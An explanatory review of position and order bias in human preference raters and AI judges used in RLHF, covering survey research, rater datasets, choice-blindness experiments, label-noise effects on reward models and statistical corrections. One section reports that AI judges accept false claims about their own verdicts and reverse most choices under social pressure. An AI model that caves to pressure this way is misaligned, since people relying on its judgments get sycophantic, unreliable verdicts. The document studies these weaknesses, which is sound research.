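Position bias is easier to test than a bias towards inaction, because an experimenter only has to swap the order of two answers and see whether the rater's choice changes. If language models learned to favour the first option from human raters, those raters should also tend to favour the first of two answers, but few researchers have checked whether they do.

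### When the first option gains and when the last does

Psychologists have long studied the idea that first impressions count for more, known as the primacy effect. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read students a list of traits said to belong to one person and asked them to describe that person. In one experiment, some students heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical, cautious, evasive", and others heard the same words in reverse. Those who heard "intelligent" first formed a favourable impression more often. But the last word sometimes had more influence, and one student wrote that "evasive" had "changed my entire idea of the person". FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to repeat Asch's work, includes a later study that found a small primacy effect.

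Asch's students combined seven traits into one picture. A rater chooses between two complete answers, which is more like picking from the options in a survey question. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed that the direction of the order effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them. People reading a list judge later options against earlier ones and have less attention left by the end. Many also stop at the first option that seems good enough, which further favours the top of the list. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, and people have the most time to consider the last, which should produce a recency effect.

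They tested the prediction about reading with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About a third of the people saw the list in reverse. Honesty was chosen by 65.7 percent of people when it was third on the card and by 48.4 percent when it was eleventh. The share who chose being considerate was 39.5 percent when it was third and 24.9 percent when it was eleventh.

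These effects are large, but Krosnick and Alwin expected primacy mainly in long lists with many acceptable options, and a rater has only two options. The largest body of evidence on two-option questions comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last. This recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2 percent of the experiments, and a primacy effect in only 1.8 percent. Recency was stronger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences, and when people had already answered many questions.

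Raters' work has all three of these features, since they judge long answers on difficult subjects, one pair after another. But they read the answers and can go back to the first one before deciding, so it isn't clear which of the two patterns should apply. The theory may not be reliable enough to settle this. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, noted that researchers had not established when each effect occurs and that many findings seemed inconsistent.

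Asking raters why they chose an answer would not help much either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position when explaining their choice.

### Measurements on model answers

One of the few published figures for human preference data suggests that raters favour the second answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released comparisons by paid annotators from the company Scale AI. Three to five people judged each pair, and they had to prefer one answer unless both were unusable. The researchers then averaged the three most similar verdicts. The second answer won in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent, while the rest were ties. With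 roughly 9,000 tasks, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured the answer they read last. But several models had written the answers, and Wang and colleagues also suggest that the stronger ones may have supplied more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right to prefer them.

The raters' helpfulness scores fit this second explanation. They scored each answer separately before choosing between the two. The second answer scored higher in 39.3 percent of tasks and the first in 33.9 percent, a gap about as large as the one in the preferences. A rater who used position only to break ties would have no reason to score the second answer as more helpful. But the same people made both judgments with both answers available, so being fresh in a rater's mind could help an answer on both measures.

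Of the 5.1-point gap, 3.7 points came from tasks where raters judged the winner only slightly better. Either a weak order effect or a small difference in quality could produce this pattern. To tell which it was, researchers could compare results for answers by the same model in each position, or have new raters judge the same pairs in reverse order.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied human biases using 75 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 750 pairs of model answers for each bias. They measured order bias as they had for AI judges, by presenting each pair in both orders and counting a judgment as biased if the same position won twice. The score was 0.20 for people and 0.32 for Vicuna, an open chat model. Koo and colleagues concluded that people have these biases too, but to a lesser degree than most models.

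The human score of 0.20 for position bias doesn't support the first half of that conclusion, because it is below Koo and colleagues' baseline of 0.24 to 0.25 for random choices. Someone who tossed a coin each time would pick the first answer twice in a quarter of the pairs and the second answer twice in another quarter.

An order effect would appear as a difference between the two shares. Vicuna chose the first answer both times in 32 percent of pairs and the second both times in 17 percent, a lean of 15 points towards the first. For the human workers, the published comparison gives only the larger share and doesn't identify the position. If their other share was also close to 20 percent, they were inconsistent but had little or no lean, whereas if it was close to zero, they had a stronger lean than Vicuna.

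A third measurement found raters much more consistent. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, researchers repeated a random tenth of the comparisons with the answers swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time on average, and neither position had a noticeable advantage overall. Position could therefore have decided at most one verdict in ten, which rules out a large bias but not one the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

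The raters for *PARIKSHA* could also decline to name a winner. When both answers contained invented content, they picked a winner only 53 percent of the time. Scale AI's raters had to pick one even when the answers were close, so an answer's position could affect their choices more.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the answers were in random order, and people had preferred the second one almost exactly half the time. Three AI judges favored the second answer, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60 percent of the time. The human figure doesn't necessarily show that people were unaffected by the order. If the researchers shuffled the answers after people had voted, the figure would be close to half however biased the voters were.

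AI judges differ in which answer position they favour. Those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, favoured the first answer on average and kept their verdict in only 64.8 percent of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. Judging by *PARIKSHA*, people seem more consistent, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was also over 90 percent consistent.

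### Order effects in neighbouring tasks

Some evidence of primacy comes from people choosing among answers written by other people. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange switched from listing equally rated answers oldest first to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page, as Krosnick and Alwin's theory would predict, so it may be small when there are only two. An earlier study of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

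Results from other comparisons are mixed. *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) asked people which pictures from the space telescope looked most like a reference picture. People favoured pictures near the start of each row, even though the order was random. This had little effect on the project's results. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether students comparing class projects favoured those they had seen first or last, and found no sign of either (p = 0.91 for last).

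Chatbot Arena and similar voting sites could provide a far better measurement, but none of them seems to have published how often the left-hand answer wins. The direct evidence on raters so far is compatible with a small recency effect, a small primacy effect or neither, so it gives little support to the premise that raters have a primacy effect that models could inherit.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

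Even a small order effect could decide many comparisons if raters' preferences are weak. To test how firmly people hold these preferences, Wu used a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces what someone has chosen. In the original version, people chose between two faces, and most didn't notice when the experimenter showed them the other face as their choice.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

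Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants never objected. One had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The substitute answer described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are unreliable, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Nine people who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

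The written reasons give a better idea of how many people were really fooled. In 21 percent of the swaps, the reason drew on the substituted answer, so the participant was defending an answer they had just rejected. In 34.5 percent, the reason matched the answer they had chosen. Another 35.5 percent were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Participants in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Wu had randomized the position of the answers, so the same data could also be used to estimate position bias.

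### AI judges under pressure

Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu replied to each explanation as if the judge had chosen the other answer, and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time.

The judges had an advantage over the people because their own explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter as their first reply, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5 percent of false claims to accepting 51.7 percent. Six judges still caught nearly every false claim, perhaps by rereading the two answers.

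Open disagreement changed judges' choices much more often. In another condition, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Among the thirteen judges with usable data, the median judge changed its choice 91.4 percent of the time. An AI judge that labels preference data usually gives one verdict and receives no objection, so this weakness matters most when the prompt includes someone else's opinion, such as an earlier rating.

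### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu's third experiment measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models on the altered data. The table shows the effects on the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters. The last column compares this model's rankings with those of a model trained on the original labels.

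| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The usual check on a reward model's quality is accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with the labels on new pairs. A developer who relied on it would hardly notice that one label in ten was wrong. The gap in score between chosen and rejected answers is more sensitive to wrong labels. It halved in the small model when 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and in the larger, 2-billion-parameter model when 33 percent were wrong.

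Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer one answer to another, and a random share $s$ of the labels are then swapped. The first answer wins this share of the recorded comparisons:

$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 80 percent, the recorded share is 74 percent if a tenth of the labels are wrong and 62 percent if three tenths are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 with no wrong labels to 1.05 and then to 0.49. But a reward model can still score the preferred answer higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

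Errors on close calls did more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest difference in score, 40 percent of the small model's verdicts changed. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest difference changed 23 percent. One would also expect raters to be least reliable on close calls.

To see how bad labels affect the answers a user would get, Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts (best-of-N sampling). A reward model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers that scored no better than random picks under the model trained on the original labels. But its own scores for the answers it picked rose steadily as the number of answers grew.

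This model also tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Randomly swapping half the labels removes any systematic link between length and winning, so this preference can't have come from the raters. A reward model can apparently favour length even when longer answers don't win more often in its training labels. The scores were very close together, though, which limits the preference's practical importance.

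### Random error and shared tilt

Wu's random swaps are a relatively mild error because they favour no particular kind of answer. Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big dataset. If two kinds of answer are equally good, chance typically shifts each kind's win rate by about 5 percentage points in 100 comparisons, but by only half a point in 10,000.

A bias that raters share, such as their preference for agreement, does not shrink in this way. If raters chose the warmer of two equally good answers 53 percent of the time, the bias would be impossible to distinguish from chance in 100 comparisons but unmistakable in 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore helps a reward model learn the bias.

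Random error and bias can be hard to tell apart, because raters who seem erratic may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found signs of this in two public datasets. They start from an old finding in survey research that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, where people score model answers, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three different times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100.

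In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's ratings for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

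The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it when hiring.

Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the rating scale. A strict rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency would also tend to keep strict raters. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show that the remaining raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

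Their evidence also concerns scores for single items. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are most concerned about judgments involving values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

### Could working conditions tilt the labels?

Raters' working conditions could also give them a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may change raters' preferences. Under strain, raters might come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. The researchers call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. Raters who work for the same company on similar material could change together, and checks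 for agreement among them would then not reveal it.

There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Most of what outsiders know about psychological strain in this industry is about content moderators, and it isn't clear how many of them also compare model answers, or whether comparing answers is stressful in the same way.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate what such a shift could do if it exists. They assume that affected raters supply a fifth of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the validating answer. An even split would then become 53 to 47 in favor of the validating answer, giving it a reward advantage of 0.12. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, which is β = 10 in the formulas above, idealized tuning would multiply that answer's odds by about 3.3 and raise its share from 50 to 77 percent. They chose these figures for illustration, and nobody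 has measured the real ones.

A large workforce offers less protection than it seems to when ratings within groups are correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the raters' average bias harder to estimate, though it doesn't make it larger.

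The most direct test would be to follow individual raters over time and check whether their preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, but companies don't publish the records this requires. Researchers could also run an experiment in which people rate answers under neutral and stressful conditions, although it would need ethical review.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study on three public versions of Tülu 3, one saved after each of instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and others ordinary factual questions. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much advice it gives. If the hypothesis about what raters reward is right, these features should appear together in answers to distressed users and be largely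 absent from other answers.

The pilot can't show that stressed raters are responsible, as its designers acknowledge. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tülu 3's preference tuning, so any change at that stage would reflect an AI judge's behavior more than people's. The pilot is meant to test whether the measurements work.

Tiredness would be a simpler state to study, and some evidence already suggests that it matters. Holbrook and colleagues found stronger recency effects in questions that came after many others. Researchers could look for the same pattern in any preference dataset that randomizes answer order and records when each rater made each choice.

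## Can a rater's preference for the first or second answer reach the reward model?

A rater's preference for the first or second answer can change a language model only if it carries over from the labels to the reward. An answer's text includes any flattery or bullet points, but not its position on the rater's screen. Most reward models read one answer at a time, so they can't detect whether it came first or second. DPO doesn't use position either, because it uses the model's probability for each answer separately. Once developers label the answers "chosen" and "rejected", the data often no longer records their order.

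The order in which a rater sees two answers can affect which one they mark as chosen, and the reward model is then trained to predict that label from the text alone. What it learns depends on how the developers ordered the answers.

### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose that coming second is worth a bonus $b$, measured on the same scale as the reward. If a rater sees $y_1$ first and $y_2$ second, the probability of choosing $y_2$ becomes

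$$P(\text{second})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)+b\big)$$

A positive $b$ is a recency effect, and a negative $b$ is a primacy effect. A rater choosing between two equally good answers picks the second 55 percent of the time when $b=0.2$ and 73 percent of the time when $b=1$. The figures derived from this formula here and below are calculations, not experimental results.

Take two answers, A and B, and let $d$ be the amount by which A's true reward exceeds B's. If the order is random, A comes second half the time, and its overall chance of winning is

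$$P(A)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(d+b)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(d-b)$$

A reward model that doesn't see the order will convert this share back into a gap using the ordinary formula, $\hat d=\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$.

When the answers are equally good, $d$ is 0 and the bonus cancels out, so the two halves add up to one half however large the bonus is.

When A is better by 1, the bonus doesn't cancel completely. With $b=1$, raters choose A 88 percent of the time when it comes second and 50 percent when it comes first. The average is 69 percent, whereas unbiased raters would choose A 73 percent of the time. The estimated gap is therefore 0.80 instead of 1. With $b=0.2$, it is 0.99. For a small bonus, the gap shrinks by roughly $\frac{b^2}{2}\tanh\frac{d}{2}$, so halving the bias cuts the error to about a quarter, whichever position the rater prefers.

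When the order is random, position bias therefore weakens the signal, but given enough comparisons it can't make the reward model rank a worse answer above a better one, because raters still choose the better answer more than half the time. The weaker signal may not matter much. In the idealized solution to the RLHF objective, the reward appears only in the product $\beta r$, so shrinking every reward gap by 20 percent would have the same effect as lowering β by 20 percent.

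A rater's preference for one position can reach the reward model if position correlates with something in the text. Suppose A's answers all come from one model, B's from another, and A's always appear second. A now wins with probability $\sigma(d+b)$, and the estimated gap is $d+b$. If the two models are equally good and $b$ is 0.2, the reward model learns to score A's answers 0.2 higher, based on whatever distinguishes them from B's, which could be their length, tone or use of headings. With β = 10, tuning could then raise the share of answers in A's style from 50 to 88 percent.

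A partial imbalance has a smaller effect. If A's answers appear second in 60 percent of comparisons, the false advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

### How large the bonus might be in human data

Leaving out the ties, the 41.6 to 36.5 split in favour of the second answer in HelpSteer2-Preference implies a bonus of

$$b=\ln\frac{41.6}{36.5}\approx 0.13$$

if the two answers in each pair were equally good. With random order, a bonus of 0.13 would reduce a true gap of 1 to 0.996, which no developer would notice.

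Real pairs differ in quality, so position decides fewer of the comparisons and the same split implies a larger bonus. If one answer were better by 2 in every pair, and the better one came first half the time, $b$ would have to be about 0.31 to produce that split. A true gap of 1 would still come out as 0.98. The dataset's creators combined several raters' verdicts, which lowers the estimate, because combining verdicts can make a slight lean in each rater look bigger.

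The greater risk is that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, a possibility Wang and colleagues raised when they released the dataset. If raters also tended to favour the second answer, the reward model would score those models' style too highly. Assuming $b=0.13$ and a 60 to 40 imbalance, the unearned advantage would be about 0.026. At β = 10, this would shift an even split to 56 percent, which is a small effect but would always favour the same models.

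### Judges that read both answers together

Some reward models have access to the order of the answers. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both answers in a single text, with the answers numbered 1 and 2, and then gives a verdict. If the raters behind its training data chose the second answer too often, the correct verdict in that data is "2" more often than "1", and the judge can learn to prefer the second answer even if the order was random. The same labels would slightly compress an ordinary reward model's scores, but they can give a pairwise judge the raters' full position bias.

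Pairwise judges show much larger order effects than the human data suggest. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on six sets of paired answers, first in the original order, then with every pair reversed, and finally in a mixed order. On one set, which tests whether a judge can identify the answer that followed the user's instructions, a judge called RRM-7B was right 29.6 percent of the time in one order and 75.8 percent in the other. With mixed orders it scored 51.0 percent, barely better than guessing. Most of its verdicts depended on which answer came first.

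The accuracy of Xu and colleagues' new judge, Rubric-ARM, varied by only 1.3 points on average between answer orders, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Rubric-ARM writes a list of criteria for each prompt before comparing the answers, and its developers shuffled the answers during training. They credit the shuffling for the improvement. However, an earlier judge that also writes criteria first varied by only 2.5 points, so the criteria may explain much of it. To isolate the effect of shuffling, they would need to test a copy of Rubric-ARM trained without it.

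The position a judge favours can also depend on the material. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had eight open models judge pairs of summaries and chat answers with known human preferences. On average, the models agreed with people 69.3 percent of the time when the human-preferred answer came second and 63.0 percent when it came first. But Mistral 7B agreed with people more often on all three datasets when the preferred answer came first. Gemma 2 27B leaned strongly towards the second answer when judging summaries and towards the first when judging harmlessness. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with people on summaries 93.8 percent of the time in one order and 27.5 percent in the other.

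He and colleagues suspect that models handle long prompts poorly and give more weight to the answer nearest the final instruction. This would explain why judges favour the second answer on average, but not why some favour the first.

Order also affects more capable models when they compare images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with human preferences between two images 88.7 percent of the time in the original order and 56.1 percent when the images were swapped. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement fell from 91.7 to 61.5 percent. Having the models write their own criteria first reduced these gaps by only a few percentage points. Also giving the models examples of human preferences with reasons narrowed them to about 9 points.

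These figures can be converted to the same scale as the human ones. If the better answer wins with log-odds of $d+b$ in the favoured position and $d-b$ in the other, $b$ is half the difference between the two log-odds.

| Judge and material | Agreement in less favoured place | Agreement in favoured place | Implied size of $b$ | Estimate of a true gap of 1, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, summaries | 27.5% | 93.8% | 1.84 | 0.50 |
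| RRM-7B, following instructions | 29.6% | 75.8% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, images | 56.1% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Average of eight judges, text | 63.0% | 69.3% | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The values for RRM-7B and GPT-5 assume that the better answer was always in the same position in the original order. All four values are rough because each row mixes easy and hard pairs. The average of the eight judges, 0.14, is close to the human estimate of 0.13, but only because judges with opposite preferences partly cancel out. The bonus for a single judge can be more than ten times as large.

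### Where AI judges get their position bias

The evidence suggests that AI judges did not learn their position bias from human raters. Their biases are often much larger than is plausible for human raters, and they differ in direction between models and even between tasks.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 models to label preferences and found that the models had position bias, especially the smaller ones. The developers had instruction-tuned these models but had not trained them with reinforcement learning, so RLHF can't have caused the bias. The remaining possible causes are pretraining, instruction tuning and the difficulty of the task. Difficulty would help explain why smaller models were more affected, and why RRM-7B's order effect was so large on a test where it could barely tell the answers apart.

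An AI judge's position bias can enter the next model's training the same way a human rater's can, but on a larger scale.

### Asking twice

An AI judge is cheap enough to run on every pair of answers in both orders, and Lee and colleagues did this to reduce position bias. They recorded the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" in each order, averaged the two results, and trained the reward model on these averages instead of on simple verdicts.

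According to the formula, this is equivalent to random order with an unlimited number of labels. It removes any advantage from always appearing second, but a judge with $b=1$ would still compress a gap of 1 to 0.80. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would avoid the compression, because

$$\tfrac12(d+b)+\tfrac12(d-b)=d$$

This relies on position adding the same bonus to every pair, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

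Xu and colleagues also ran Rubric-ARM with the answers in both orders. When they used it in reinforcement learning, it compared each new answer with a reference answer from the model that produced it. An answer earned 1 point for winning in both orders, half a point for winning in only one, and nothing for losing in both. If position alone decides the verdicts, every answer earns half a point, and the model being trained learns nothing from the comparison.

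For DPO, they kept only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. This removes the position bonus too, but it changes the strength of the preference. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that A wins both rather than B are

$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(d-b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(-d+b)}=e^{2d}$$

Filtering the data this way removes the position bonus but doubles the gap between the answers. An answer that should win 73 percent of comparisons wins 88 percent of those that remain, because each label kept represents two votes instead of one. The filtering therefore also pushes the model harder towards the judge's preferences, unless developers lower β to compensate.

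Another option is to have the judge score each answer on its own, so that order can't affect the score. In a comparison by He and colleagues, separate scores agreed with people more often than pairwise judgments did for every judge tested. For GPT-4, agreement was 79.1 percent with separate scores and 55.6 percent with pairwise judgments on harmlessness, but 73.8 and 73.7 percent on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues similarly had a small PaLM 2 model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time to those from a model tuned with pairwise labels from a judge of the same size. Position bias may account for part of this difference, but the new method also dropped the separate reward model, which gets out of date as the language model changes. Lee and colleagues designed the method mainly to solve that problem.

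### Do raters decide on the opening?

A rater can also give too much weight to the start of a single answer. Someone who reads the opening closely and skims the rest will favour answers that start well. Unlike the order of two answers, the order of words is part of the text, so an ordinary reward model could learn this bias in full. Tuning a language model on those scores might then improve its first paragraphs more than the rest of its answers.

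Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut off both answers in every pair partway through, kept the original label, and trained reward models on the shortened answers. The table shows the reward models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench for three public comparison datasets.

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
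|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Discarding half of every answer did little harm overall, and it helped with the RLHFlow data. Results were similar with DPO, where a Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on full answers had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.9 percent against a standard baseline, and one tuned on half answers had a rate of 25.2 percent.

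Accuracy changed more in some categories than it did overall. When only 40 percent of each Skywork answer was used, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81 to 70 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70 to 81 percent. Almost all the improvement with RLHFlow also came from reasoning. Overall accuracy may therefore have held up partly because gains on mathematics and code offset losses on conversation.

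More importantly, the experiment can't show whether raters decided early or the answers differed early. Qi and colleagues use the example of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One answer begins by stating that 9.9 is bigger, and the other that 9.11 is. The first sentence is enough to predict the label, but a rater who read every word would make the same choice. Even when the openings differ less clearly, the model that writes the better opening will usually write the better ending too, so the opening can predict the rater's choice without having caused it.

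Some of the labels also come from AI. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and Wang and colleagues noted that the data behind Skywork's reward models also included GPT-4's judgements. If a rater did decide early, that rater may have been an AI.

Another result from Qi and colleagues suggests that the endings matter. They predicted which answer was preferred by comparing the probabilities that a DPO-tuned model and its starting model gave to each text. The predictions were fairly good from the opening alone, but they kept improving as more of the text was included. If the labels depended only on the openings, the rest should have added little.

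As a control, researchers could train another reward model on the second half of each answer. If it did equally well, the difference in quality would run through the whole text rather than only the opening. To test the raters, researchers could take answers made up of separate points, such as a list of tips, and put the best tip first in one version and last in another. Raters who decide early should favour the version that starts with the best tip.

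### Correcting for order

Randomizing the order of answers before human raters see them costs nothing and prevents a preference for one position from becoming a preference for one model's style. Shuffling the answers afterwards doesn't change the labels. Showing raters every pair in both orders would be better still, but it doubles the cost of labeling.

Pairwise judges can learn the position bonus even from randomly ordered pairs, so they need a further step. Wang and colleagues added a flipped copy of each training example, with the answers swapped and the verdict changed to match. Their judge, which writes a justification before naming the better answer, scored 88.1 on RewardBench with the flipped copies and 86.8 without them. The improvement came mainly from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 76.1 to 82.2 percent. Scores for ordinary chat and reasoning fell by about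 a point each.

Wang and colleagues attribute the overall gain to reduced position bias. That is plausible, but flipping also doubles the number of training examples, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how often the judge changes its verdict when the order changes. Ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons did better. They score each answer alone, so they need no flipping, and the best of those that started from scratch scored 92.7.

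Flipping the order of the answers can't correct a wrong label. If a rater chose B only because it came second, the judge is trained on two examples that label B as better, one with B in each position. It no longer learns to prefer the second answer, but it still learns to prefer B.

A more direct correction is to include $b$ in the reward model's loss. The developer records which answer the rater saw second, estimates $b$ along with the rewards, and leaves $b$ out when scoring new answers. If the formula is right, this recovers the true gap instead of a compressed one. No one seems to have published a test of this on preference data for language models. Wang and colleagues knew the order of the answers in their dataset, but the loss functions they compared had no term for that order.

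The correction requires the order of the answers to vary independently of which model wrote them. If one model's answers always come second, the data determine only the sum $d+b$, and $d$ and $b$ cannot be estimated separately. The correction must also allow $b$ to differ between raters. If half the raters had $b=1$ and the other half $b=-1$, each position would win equally often and a single $b$ would be estimated at zero, but a true gap of 1 would be estimated at 0.80. Estimating $b$ for each rater would solve this, as long as each had judged enough pairs.

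Others have proposed changing how much the reward model trusts each comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the reward gap by a factor $w$, which represents how rational the rater was on that occasion:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\,[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big),\qquad w=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

(This factor is called β, but it is not the optimization strength.) An AI judge reads the prompt, the answers and the choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ and the steepness $k$ determine how the weight falls as $D$ rises. With θ = 0.5 and $k$ = 10, a choice with $D$ = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, while one with $D$ = 0.9 gets 0.02.

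They tested this on the Malberg benchmark of managers' decisions, leaving out stereotyping. For each question, they paired the least biased option with the most biased one, then simulated unreliable raters by marking the most biased option as better three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning. The tuned model chose the least biased option 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before tuning. A model tuned with the usual fixed $w$ chose it only about 1.7 percent of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favoured that option.

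The method can overturn such a majority because three labels with a weight of 0.02 count for much less than one with a weight of 0.98. The AI judge in effect overrules the raters, so the result depends on the judge's accuracy. Across the 29 biases, improvement closely followed that accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The tuned model improved by over 80 points where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, and by at most 1 point where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model decide which human preferences to discount risks paternalism. They also had to show the judge each pair in both orders, because its verdicts could depend on position.

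This method is poorly suited to order effects. The judge can recognize a choice that commits the sunk cost fallacy from the text of the answer, but an answer chosen because it came second may look sensible. The judge would need to know the order, and even then $w$ could not represent a preference for one position. When two answers are equally good, the gap is zero, so multiplying it by any $w$ still predicts an even split. Lowering $w$ makes the reward model learn less from a doubtful comparison, but describing a rater who picks the second of two equal answers 55 percent of the time requires a separate term like $b$.

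## Do tuned models show stronger order effects than base models?

If preference tuning passes raters' position bias on to language models, a tuned model should favour the raters' preferred position more than its base model does. The paper that raised this possibility could not test it because it had no base model for comparison. In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify sentences by choosing from a numbered list of labels, then shuffled the list and asked again. On TACRED, a dataset with 42 labels for how two things in a sentence are related, the answer changed in 87.9 percent of cases. On Banking77, which has 77 labels for what a bank customer might want, it changed in 35.7 percent. ChatGPT favoured labels near the top of the list, and asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference.

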